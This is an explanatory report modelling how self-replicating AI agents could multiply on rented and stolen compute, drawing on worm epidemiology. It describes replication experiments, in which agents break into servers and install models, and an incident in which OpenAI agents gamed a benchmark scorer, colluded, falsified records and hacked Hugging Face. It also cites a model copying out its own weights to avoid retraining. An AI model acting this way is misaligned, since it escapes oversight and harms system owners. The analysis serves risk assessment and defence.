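# Population dynamics of self-propagating AI agents on rented and stolen compute

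## What are self-propagating agents, and what do they need in order to multiply?

A self-propagating AI agent is an AI system that can set up working copies of itself, each able to do the same. An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, open accounts, send messages and spend money. It can work for hours or days without a person approving each step. If such an agent gets itself running on a second computer, there are two agents, and each can in principle copy itself again to make four.

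Researchers have discussed self-propagating agents since at least 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes this as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. The closest precedent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines without human input. An ordinary worm has a fixed set of methods and tends to fail on machines its writer did not foresee, whereas an AI agent could adapt to an unfamiliar device.

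Somebody can clean up a single stray copy of an agent as a security incident. It is harder to deal with a population of copies that replaces its losses faster than people can inflict them. Ecologists and epidemiologists have equations for such populations, but applying them means deciding what to count as an individual, which is not obvious for software.

### What counts as one more agent

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) calls one member of the population a unit. A unit is an active AI system, with its model, tools, memory and budget, that can contribute to later attempts to add more units. Machines, processes and calls to a model do not count as units. An agent that copies its files to fifty servers has not added a unit until one of those copies is working and able to help add others. An agent that hijacks a hundred machines and uses them all to run itself faster is still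 one unit, and so is a controlling program with a dozen helpers if they act as one system.

The definition is broader than the word "replication" suggests. A population can also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running, which doesn't require transferring any files.

Some models of botnets, which are sets of hijacked machines under common control, distinguish machines that an attacker has merely broken into from those that have joined the network and take orders. For AI agents, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a replication test called "recursive replication", in which an agent must create and deploy copies of itself across a network and the copies must then do the same. Copies that run but cannot replicate produce no further growth, however many there are.

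### What the copies consist of

An agent has several parts, and only some of them have to travel.

The largest part to copy is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that encode what the model can do. They may be the agent's own, taken from its developer's servers without permission, or those of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The forum writer eggsyntax (2026) estimates in *Personality Self-Replicators* that a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. Sending that much data over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days. The copy then needs hardware that can run it, but it can keep thinking without any company's cooperation, which is why most earlier concern about replication focused on weights.

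An agent can also multiply without copying its model. Many agents call a model over the internet, through an account with the company that runs it, and keep only the surrounding software, some stored memory and the account key on their own computer. Copying those is enough to make another agent for as long as the account stays open. RepliBench, a set of replication tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, includes this case under the label "API only".

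A persona is even lighter. It is a short text of instructions that any sufficiently able model can take up. The main example eggsyntax uses is OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became very popular in early 2026. Anyone can download the program for free and choose a model provider, so a few text files of around 50 kilobytes are what distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Even with a long history attached, these files take about a second to send on that slow home connection. In eggsyntax's terms, an agent that copies such files elsewhere and runs the copy is a "personality self-replicator". The term excludes chatbot characters that spread because people pass them on.

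The distinction between an account-based agent and a persona is loose. In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax points out that a persona by default controls no model and calls one of the leading providers like any other user. It differs from an account-based agent because it can change models. If one company cuts it off, the same text can continue the lineage on another company's model or an open-weight one.

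In the same forum discussion, eggsyntax expected that once models are good enough, weight-copying agents would outcompete personas in most places because weight-copying agents are much harder to shut down. But personas could still survive in some niches where weight-copying agents could not. For example, a cheap web server that could never run a large model can still host a program that calls one. This argument is an analogy with ecology and has no measurements to support it. Small models have also since made the difference less clear, because the replicators that worry Zhou and Freeman are light enough to run on smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

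### Rented and stolen compute

Whatever travels, the copy needs a computer to run on, and there are two broad ways to get one.

Rented compute is computing power bought from a cloud company, a marketplace for graphics processors or a model provider, and somebody has to keep paying for it. A small agent may run for a while on free trials or a credit card that its user left accessible, but eggsyntax expects that over time it would need to raise its own funds. An agent on rented compute can stop running because it runs out of money, a payment company blocks it, the hosting company closes the account, or the model provider refuses its calls. Several of these services are chokepoints, meaning that many agents would depend on them and few organisations control them.

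Stolen compute is computing power used without the owner's permission. An agent pays nothing for it, but attempts to take it can fail, and each one risks being noticed. The agent also loses machines when their owners reset them, repair the flaw that let it in, or switch them off. Criminals have faced these conditions for years in cryptojacking, the use of other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, which Crawley and Tanaka take as the precedent for agents running on stolen compute.

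Stolen accounts fall between the two. In LLMjacking, somebody uses stolen accounts or keys to run language models at the victim's expense. The agent pays nothing, but the model still runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can cut off every user of a stolen key at once. By contrast, hijacked devices that run their own copy of the weights have no central point to shut off, as Zhou and Freeman note. A population could use both kinds of compute, in which case a measure that works on one, such as stricter payment checks, would not affect the agents on the other.

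Black and colleagues divide self-propagation into four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, replicating onto new compute, and persisting there for long periods. A persona can propagate without obtaining the weights. Of the other three abilities, obtaining resources and replicating determine how fast new units appear, while persistence determines how fast old ones disappear.

### Additions minus losses

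The size of a population changes by what it gains less what it loses. For agents that work independently of one another, Crawley and Tanaka write this as

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

where dN/dt is the rate at which the population changes. The other symbols have the meanings below, with a set of invented values to show how the equation behaves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of units | 100 at the start |
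| τ | average time that an attempt to add units takes | 1 week |
| q | chance that one unit's attempt succeeds | 0.15 |
| κ | average number of units that a success adds | 2 |
| μ | loss rate: share of existing units that disappear in that time | 0.20 |

In the first week, the 100 units make 100 attempts. Fifteen succeed and add 30 new units, while 20 of the old ones disappear, leaving 110. The population is growing at about 10 per cent a week.

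The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of new units that one unit sets up before it is lost. With a one-in-five chance of disappearing each week, a unit lasts five weeks on average, and it adds 0.3 units a week, so its reproduction number, κq/μ, is 1.5. The population grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Crawley and Tanaka express the same condition in terms of skill, with growth requiring a success rate above μ/κ, which here is 10 per cent. Someone trying to stop this population would not have to find every unit, because raising weekly losses from 20 to 30 per cent would halt its growth and raising them further would make it shrink.

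The doubling time of a growing population is τ ln 2/(κq − μ), or about seven weeks here. Left alone for a year, the 100 units would become roughly 18,000. The reproduction number alone does not determine how fast the population grows. If an attempt took a day instead of a week, and the other values applied to each day, the reproduction number would still be 1.5 but the population would double in one week. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on small household devices to have a doubling time of days, which they describe as slow.

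These are averages, which small populations do not follow closely. If the example population starts with one unit, each success adds exactly two units, and successes and losses occur at random, the population dies out about three times in four, even though its reproduction number is 1.5. If it starts with ten units, it dies out only about 6 per cent of the time.

The growth cannot last either. The equation treats κ as constant, so it assumes that machines, accounts and money never become scarce. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge this, and suggest letting κ depend on N where scarcity matters. If 30,000 machines are suitable and κ falls in a straight line from 2 towards zero as the population fills them, additions match losses at 10,000 units and the population settles there. That level is its carrying capacity, the largest population that the available machines or money can sustain. It is well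 below the number of suitable machines because the surviving units have to keep replacing those that are lost. It is also sensitive to the loss rate. With weekly losses of 25 per cent instead of 20, the population would settle at 5,000.

The equation has two other simplifications. The loss rate in it does not depend on population size, but a larger population may be easier to detect, in which case the loss rate rises with size and growth levels off sooner. Each unit also has the same chance of success however many others there are, which collaboration between agents could change.

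### When selection begins

Crawley and Tanaka simplify their equation by assuming that the proportions of each kind of unit stay the same as the total population rises or falls. Natural selection shifts those proportions, and it requires three conditions: units vary, their copies inherit at least some of the differences, and those differences affect how many further units each one leaves, whether through more additions or fewer losses. It doesn't require anyone to intend the result or the agents to want to survive.

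Personas easily meet the first two conditions. As eggsyntax describes it, a mutation can be as small as a line that an agent adds to its own personality file or history, and the next copy inherits that line. These files can also split and merge freely, so there would be no clear species. Computers copy model weights exactly, however, so a population running one open-weight model would have to get its variation from instructions, stored memories or a switch to another model.

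Unlike organisms and computer worms, an agent can redesign itself on purpose. It can examine why it failed and rewrite its instructions before making the next copy, so deliberate problem-solving and blind selection could act on the same text at once. eggsyntax sees this as a reason to expect fast escalation after a first success. That may be right, but the three conditions guarantee only that the mix of personas will change. If most edits make a persona worse at the job than its parent, or if the whole line falls below a reproduction number of 1, selection will have few improvements to act on before the population dies out, as many lineages in nature do.

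### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of AI agents outside a test. Crawley and Tanaka, writing in October, present their theory as a prediction made before anyone has observed such a takeoff. In the same month, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorted the year's events by type. AI agents had broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to hold them, but full escape remained hypothetical.

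In the best known of the year's alarming AI incidents, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's own network, shared the weaknesses they had found and coordinated attacks on outside systems. Crawley and Tanaka count this as recruitment, so it is probably the nearest thing yet to a population adding members. But the recruits were systems already running, and a group that gains members this way has not shown that it can find its own compute or replace its losses. All the incidents reported by August arose while companies or institutes were testing hacking ability, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, and only the Hugging Face one involved an AI breaking out.

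Later headlines do not change the answer. At the end of November, *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) divided them into the Hugging Face escape, a wrongly configured test at Anthropic, a trust problem between the coding tool Cursor and the computers it runs on, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of the four is a self-sustaining population. An older case, which Live Science recalled in May in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is not one either. An experimental agent built by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. It took compute, which is one of the things a population would need, but the article does not mention it making copies of itself.

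The lack of reports is only partly reassuring. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. A well-behaved replicator on rented compute would be especially easy to miss because, as eggsyntax observes, it looks from outside like any other web application that calls a language model. A population that was large or did visible damage would probably have been discovered by now, but a few dozen replicators that paid their bills and drew no attention might not have been.

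## How close are AI systems to copying themselves without help?

By late 2026, AI agents had carried out the whole cycle of self-propagation in tests. They broke into a computer, installed a model on it, and started a copy that did the same to the next computer. But the researchers had picked machines that were easy to break into and had told the agents to spread. None of these tests required agents to find targets on the open internet and keep their numbers up while defenders removed copies.

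### Early tests of separate steps

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves. The systems did not have to break in anywhere, so the tests measured whether a model could move its own files and get the copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 70 per cent success rate for the Fudan system built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, and notes that it had direct access to the target machine.

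RepliBench came out a month later and covered a wider range of abilities, with 86 tasks in 20 groups. Black and colleagues ran five leading models on it and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded on many components and were improving fast. In 15 of the 20 groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten tries. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of single tries would meet it. The tasks were also separate, and the chance of failure rises when an agent has to do several in a row. An agent that completes each of four stages half the time will complete all four about 6 per cent of the time.

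The AI Security Institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the ability less weight in their safety rules. Both had listed autonomous replication as requiring safeguards, but by May 2026 OpenAI no longer held up releases over it, and Anthropic had dropped it from the thresholds for its stricter protections.

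### Breaking in as well as copying

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, combined the steps in May 2026. Each run started with an agent on one machine and a web server that the researchers had built with one simple security flaw. In a single prompt, they named the server and told the agent to break in and install a working model there. They gave no further help, and counted a run as a success if the new copy responded to queries.

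Closed models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so in their runs the agent installed the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead. (The number before the B in a model's name is its parameter count in billions.) These are the results on the first server:

| Model | Weights | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
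| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
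| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The older Claude models could break in but struggled to copy themselves afterward. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs, but only two ended with a working copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a copy working in 29. Qwen3.5-122B's largest drop in success also came after the break-in, when it had to hand the copying over to a second agent.

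The copies could make further copies. The researchers ran copies of Qwen3.5-122B against a second server and then a third, each with a different kind of flaw. Excluding runs with a refusal, 9 per cent of runs on the second server and 6 per cent on the third produced another working copy. The decline from 19 per cent on the first server probably reflects differences between the servers, because copying does not degrade the weights. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human intervention, before the researchers stopped it.

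Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets in their experiment were very easy to break into. The servers had no intrusion detection or other defensive layers, and they kept login details where real web applications rarely do. The researchers argue that AI hacking skills are advancing anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but its success rates are still weak evidence of how AI systems would perform against machines with ordinary protection.

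The size of the weights further limits which machines a model can copy itself to. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and few servers on the internet have graphics processors with enough memory to run it. But Air and colleagues note that capable models are getting smaller and suitable servers more common. Qwen3.6-27B already runs on a single A100, a data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

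They also suggest that a large model might get around its size through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. That looks harder than copying files. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had small models reproduce in several ways, including by training a new model on their own output. The paper concludes that this route is technically and economically infeasible for a large model for now.

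Sceptics can also point out that anyone watching the network should notice so much data moving, and Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle. But people who run AI models routinely transfer files of this size, and the agents' methods varied between runs. Each replication also took only 30 to 60 minutes, whereas large organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant.

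Suppose that a copy makes one attempt an hour and lasts ten days before somebody finds and removes it. At the third server's 6 per cent success rate, its 240 attempts would produce about 14 new copies, which is its reproduction number. If refusals count as failures, the success rate falls to 1.4 per cent and the reproduction number to just over three. The population would grow exponentially in either case. But this calculation assumes that every attempt has a fresh, badly protected server with suitable processors, and the experiment supplied one by giving the agent its target's name. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck in the wild, but they did not test this.

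### A worm made from small models

The Palisade agents moved from one server to the next in a chain. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers tested an AI worm on an isolated network of 33 hosts, which is closer to the setting in which worms spread. They found that small, free models were enough to build a working worm. They explain on cleverhans, a research website, that they wanted to check this because public debate had focused on the largest models and dismissed small open-weight ones as too weak to be a serious threat.

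An AI worm doesn't need to be reliable to spread through a network, because if it fails against one machine, it can try another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, covered an AI worm experiment in which about 37 per cent of full attacks succeeded. If attempts at that rate were independent, a worm that could reach five machines would have a 90 per cent chance of taking at least one. Clark found the rate high enough to be concerning, but low enough for the test to remain useful for measuring future open-weight models.

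A test on an isolated network can show that a worm works, but not how far it would spread outside. The researchers choose how many machines are vulnerable and how well connected they are, and both affect how fast any worm spreads, with or without AI. The Toronto result does weaken the hope that only companies with the largest models would have to worry about this.

### From servers to television boxes

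If suitable servers are scarce, a population of agents could look for worse computers that are easier to find. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested whether household devices would be good enough, running several experiments that each covered a different part of the problem.

Researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes, each costing about $55 and with 4 gigabytes of memory, and split Google's open-weight Gemma 4 model between them. No single box could hold the 26-billion-parameter model, but together they could run it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). It ran extremely slowly, at 0.39 tokens a second, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026, *Claude团队又搞事*). A token is a short word or a piece of one. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many such answers to install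 one copy.

Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of cheap TV boxes and routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that a population that took over that many devices could run about 133,000 copies at once, one on each group of 15. Together, the devices would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 data-centre processors. The estimate of 133,000 copies seems generous, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared one local network. Few homes have that many, and boxes in different homes would have to pass their partial results over the internet.

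In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a laptop, had to get another small model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and succeeded on eight. When it could read notes from earlier attempts, its success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, with no change to its weights. A lineage that passes on its notes could therefore improve at this task even if every copy has identical weights. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, because the small model could not formulate useful questions.

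The full cycle took place on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence.

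According to 华尔街见闻, however, GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine rather than a copy of itself, as in the Palisade runs in which Claude installed Qwen. A self-sufficient lineage on household devices would need a single model capable enough to do the work and small enough to fit, and the experiment did not produce one.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, raised other objections, which Nolan reports. The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Kurtzer concluded that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and had still failed to support its headline. The instructions matter for whether an AI would spread uninvited, but less for how a population would grow, since a criminal could give the same instructions. Kimwolf's size suggests that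 there are many badly protected TV boxes, but a test on a network where every machine is open cannot measure what share of real devices a worm could enter or how quickly it would find them.

Zhou and Freeman's doubling time of days for such a population is a projection from experiments that were never run together on real devices, and nobody has observed it. It is plausible given how slowly TV boxes run, and that slowness would give defenders more time than they have against the fastest conventional worms. Network traffic would also give defenders more evidence than it does in data centres. Even a compressed model of a few billion parameters takes up several gigabytes, and it is unusual for a TV box to send files of that size to other devices. Such transfers are routine only for servers that run AI models, which are scarce compared with household devices.

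Zhou and Freeman forecast that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. As of early December, the forecast is still open. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already completed the full replication cycle in May, before the forecast was made, but it did so on powerful servers, where installing a model is much easier than on a cheap device with unfamiliar software. Even if small models catch up on schedule, Zhou and Freeman say only that replicators carrying their own small models "may be possible soon after".

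### How far behind are open-weight models?

Agents that carry their own weights will mostly run open-weight models. The time by which these models lag behind closed ones therefore roughly indicates when abilities seen in the best closed models could appear in a population that no company can switch off.

Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). In hacking, which is more relevant here, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October).

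In Palisade's tests of replication itself, Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only two months before the study came out, but it was far behind Claude Opus 4.6. The tie with GPT-5.4 is uncertain because one model had 48 runs and the other had 36, so the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 50 per cent. The Qwen models could also divide the job between two agents while the closed models worked alone, so the comparison was not quite like for like.

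If Epoch AI's delay also held for replication, open-weight models would have reached the February level of Opus 4.6 by about September 2026. GLM-5.2's performance in October is consistent with that, although Anthropic's test differed from Palisade's. But the best open-weight models are too large for most computers that a population could steal. A population on household devices would have to wait for smaller models to catch up, which is why Zhou and Freeman made their forecast about those.

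Agents that call a closed model through a rented or stolen account avoid the delay because they can use the best public model on the day it comes out.

### Would they try, and what happened at OpenAI?

In the Palisade and Anthropic experiments, people told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues collect mixed evidence on whether agents would do so on their own. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the models' measured ability to do so rose. Other researchers have provoked such behaviour. In a 2025 study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and came under operational pressure. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared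 with 0.5 per cent in the control condition.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best evidence so far of what large numbers of agents will do together without instructions. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat. While looking, they noticed traces of other agents in an internal system that all the agents used.

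One agent set up a message board on 8 July, and more than 50 others joined within hours. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

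The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had not found a way to fool it by 13 July.

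The agents cooperated surprisingly well. One agent handed out around a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, and these persuaded agents with little working time left to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the others. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They went ahead to help the shared effort, and because of what Wijk and colleagues describe as a general inclination to help their peers.

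The agents coordinated and broke into systems without authorisation, but they did not form a self-sustaining population. OpenAI had started every one of them on its own computers, and the board's membership grew as OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of all the central coordinators of the attack that investigators had identified. The investigators could not establish why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Even if each recruit counts as a new unit, as it does for Crawley and Tanaka, the population could never exceed the number of agents that OpenAI chose to run.

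The agents did gain some stolen compute, an online workspace that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. They used it to reach the internet more easily. If they had used it to start more agents, the incident would have been much closer to self-propagation.

What agents learned remained available after their runs ended, so later agents could build on it without being copies of them. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, received a file of the founder's research, and later became the main coordinator. Some agents also set up automatic messages to report to the board after their runs ended.

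The investigation was limited because its three authors spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale as far as the authors could tell. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has said that the agents went on to compromise more of its internal systems after 13 July, outside the period that Wijk and colleagues examined. One of the three, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

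## How fast have computer worms spread, and what stopped them?

Unlike AI agents, conventional worms have already spread across the open internet. The fastest infected nearly every vulnerable machine within minutes. Defenders rarely stopped a fast worm once it had started spreading, and several of the best-known outbreaks ended because the worm ran out of machines to infect or because of something in its own code. Patches and filters were more effective over the following years, because they left later worms with too few machines to infect.

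### The S-shaped curve

In the simplest epidemic model of a worm, a machine is either vulnerable or infected, and an infected machine stays infected for good. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, write the model as

dJ/dt = βJ(N − J)

where J is the number of infected machines, N is the number that the worm could ever infect, and β is the infection rate. At the start nearly all N machines are available, so J doubles at regular intervals of ln 2/βN. By the time the worm has half of them, half of its successful hits land on machines it has already infected, and each copy adds new machines at half the original rate. The result is an S-shaped curve known as logistic growth.

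A worm outbreak can look small for most of the time it is spreading. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, a worm takes about 15 doubling times to get from one infected machine to a tenth of the total, and only about six more to get from a tenth to nine-tenths.

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Its first version spread poorly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same list of internet addresses. A corrected version appeared on the morning of 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of about 2,000 a minute, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its doubling time as 37 minutes, but the growth curve in *Code-Red* rises at a rate of 1.6 an hour, which implies 26 minutes.

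### Removal and the epidemic threshold

The logistic model leaves out the people who clean, patch and disconnect infected machines. A standard model from the study of diseases adds them. If S is the number of machines still vulnerable, I the number infected and active, and γ the share of active infections that people remove in each unit of time, then

dI/dt = (βS − γ)I

The outbreak grows only while S is larger than γ/β, or equivalently while the reproduction number, βS/γ, is above 1.

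To match Code Red, Zou and colleagues assumed a million vulnerable machines, with β at 0.8 divided by a million and γ at 0.05, which gives a reproduction number of 16 at the start. To keep such a worm below the threshold, people would have to patch about 94 per cent of the machines beforehand, or remove infected ones 16 times as fast.

Slower malware often fails to reach the threshold. IBM researchers began publishing epidemic models of computer viruses in 1991, when viruses mostly travelled on floppy disks. In *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), the threshold depends on whether a virus's birth rate exceeds its death rate. The birth rate is the chance each day that an infected computer passes the virus on, and the death rate is the chance that somebody finds and removes it. In one simulation of 100 computers, the birth rate was five times the death rate, and the virus spread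 until the number of infected computers levelled off. In another, the birth rate was 10 per cent below the death rate, and the virus died out after infecting a few machines.

They compared the theory with six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10 per cent had ever turned up in a real incident, and the ten most common caused two-thirds of all incidents in the latest year. An earlier IBM paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), attributed this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. Even the successful viruses spread slowly, because people mostly swapped disks within small circles. A virus often reached computers it had already infected, so infections could grow almost linearly instead of exponentially.

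The IBM records also show what happens when the death rate jumps for a short time. In early 1992, news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of hard disks on 6 March. Very few people lost data, but many bought anti-virus software and checked their computers, and they found large numbers of other viruses. One called Stoned turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports of viruses then fell for a few months before rising again. The model predicts this for a virus that stays above the threshold in normal times, because a single clean-up lowers the number of infections without changing the rates that produced them.

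White and colleagues concluded that anti-virus software worked well inside particular organisations, but that changes in computers themselves had more effect on which viruses spread worldwide. The Brain virus, for example, spread when people started their PCs from a floppy disk. It became rare once most PCs started from hard disks instead, without anyone having to hunt it down. Current changes in hardware and model sizes favour AI agents that carry their own weights.

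### Why Code Red slowed down

The logistic model cannot explain why Code Red's activity fell during its last five hours on 19 July, because the number of infected machines never falls in that model. Zou and colleagues proposed a "two-factor" model in which people respond to the outbreak and the worm's own traffic slows its spread.

The first factor is the human response. People removed infected machines, as in the disease model, but also patched machines the worm had not yet reached. In the model, this patching also spreads like an epidemic, speeding up as the worm infects more machines and more people hear of it.

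The second factor is congestion. Every copy of Code Red sent a constant stream of connection attempts to random addresses, and the traffic made some internet routers run out of memory and restart. Zou and colleagues represent the effect with an infection rate that falls as the number of active infections rises:

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

They set η at 3 for Code Red, so each copy would spread at about half its original rate when a fifth of all machines were active.

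In the two-factor model, active infections peak and then decline, as they did in the actual outbreak. More than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had become inactive before midnight. In this model, Code Red had reached about 60 per cent of vulnerable servers online by 19:00 UTC, whereas researchers who fitted the logistic curve had concluded that it had reached almost all of them.

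Chance made almost no difference at this scale. Zou and colleagues ran their simulation 100 times with a million machines, ten of them infected at the start, and the highest and lowest infection curves never differed by more than 0.227 per cent of the population. Chance matters much more in the first section's example, where a population starting from a single unit usually dies out.

The good fit is weak evidence for the model, because Zou and colleagues chose its values after the event to match a single day of one worm. With several values to adjust, they could have matched many other curves. The fit cannot establish how much of the slowdown came from patching and how much from congestion. They acknowledge that predicting a new worm's spread would require some way of finding these values in advance. But they are right to warn more generally that extending a worm's early exponential growth,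 or even a logistic curve fitted to it, is likely to overestimate how far the worm will spread.

Neither factor stopped Code Red that night. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC, and it did. When it started again on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 machines on the first day. Moore and colleagues think patching probably explains the drop from July. By then, people had downloaded Microsoft's patch more than a million times, but the worm still reached about three-quarters as many machines as before. (Both counts cover a day or less. Over longer periods they become unreliable because many computers change their internet address.)

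Restarting a computer removed Code Red from its memory but did not fix the flaw the worm exploited. On 19 July so many copies were searching for targets that some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

### Slammer, and how much time people have

Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software. It was only 376 bytes long, and a copy did not have to wait for a reply from one machine before trying the next. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

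Congestion also slowed Slammer, much sooner than it had slowed Code Red. After about three minutes, its copies were together making 55 million infection attempts a second and competing for the same network connections. The worm did nothing except spread, but it still disrupted cash machines, an emergency call centre and airline flights.

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise, and that kind of traffic had few other uses. The blocks relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before they began. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond by hand to a worm this fast and that defences would have to be automatic.

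A population takes between 16 and 17 doublings to grow from one machine to 100,000, so the time needed depends on how fast it doubles. The table compares Slammer and Code Red with a population that doubles every three days, assuming growth never slows. Three days is one reading of the doubling time of "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect for AI replicators on household devices.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 1,000 machines | Time to reach 100,000 machines | Average life of an infection that would halt growth |
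|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 85 seconds | 2 minutes 21 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 6 hours 9 minutes | 10 hours 15 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 3 days | 30 days | 50 days | 4.3 days |

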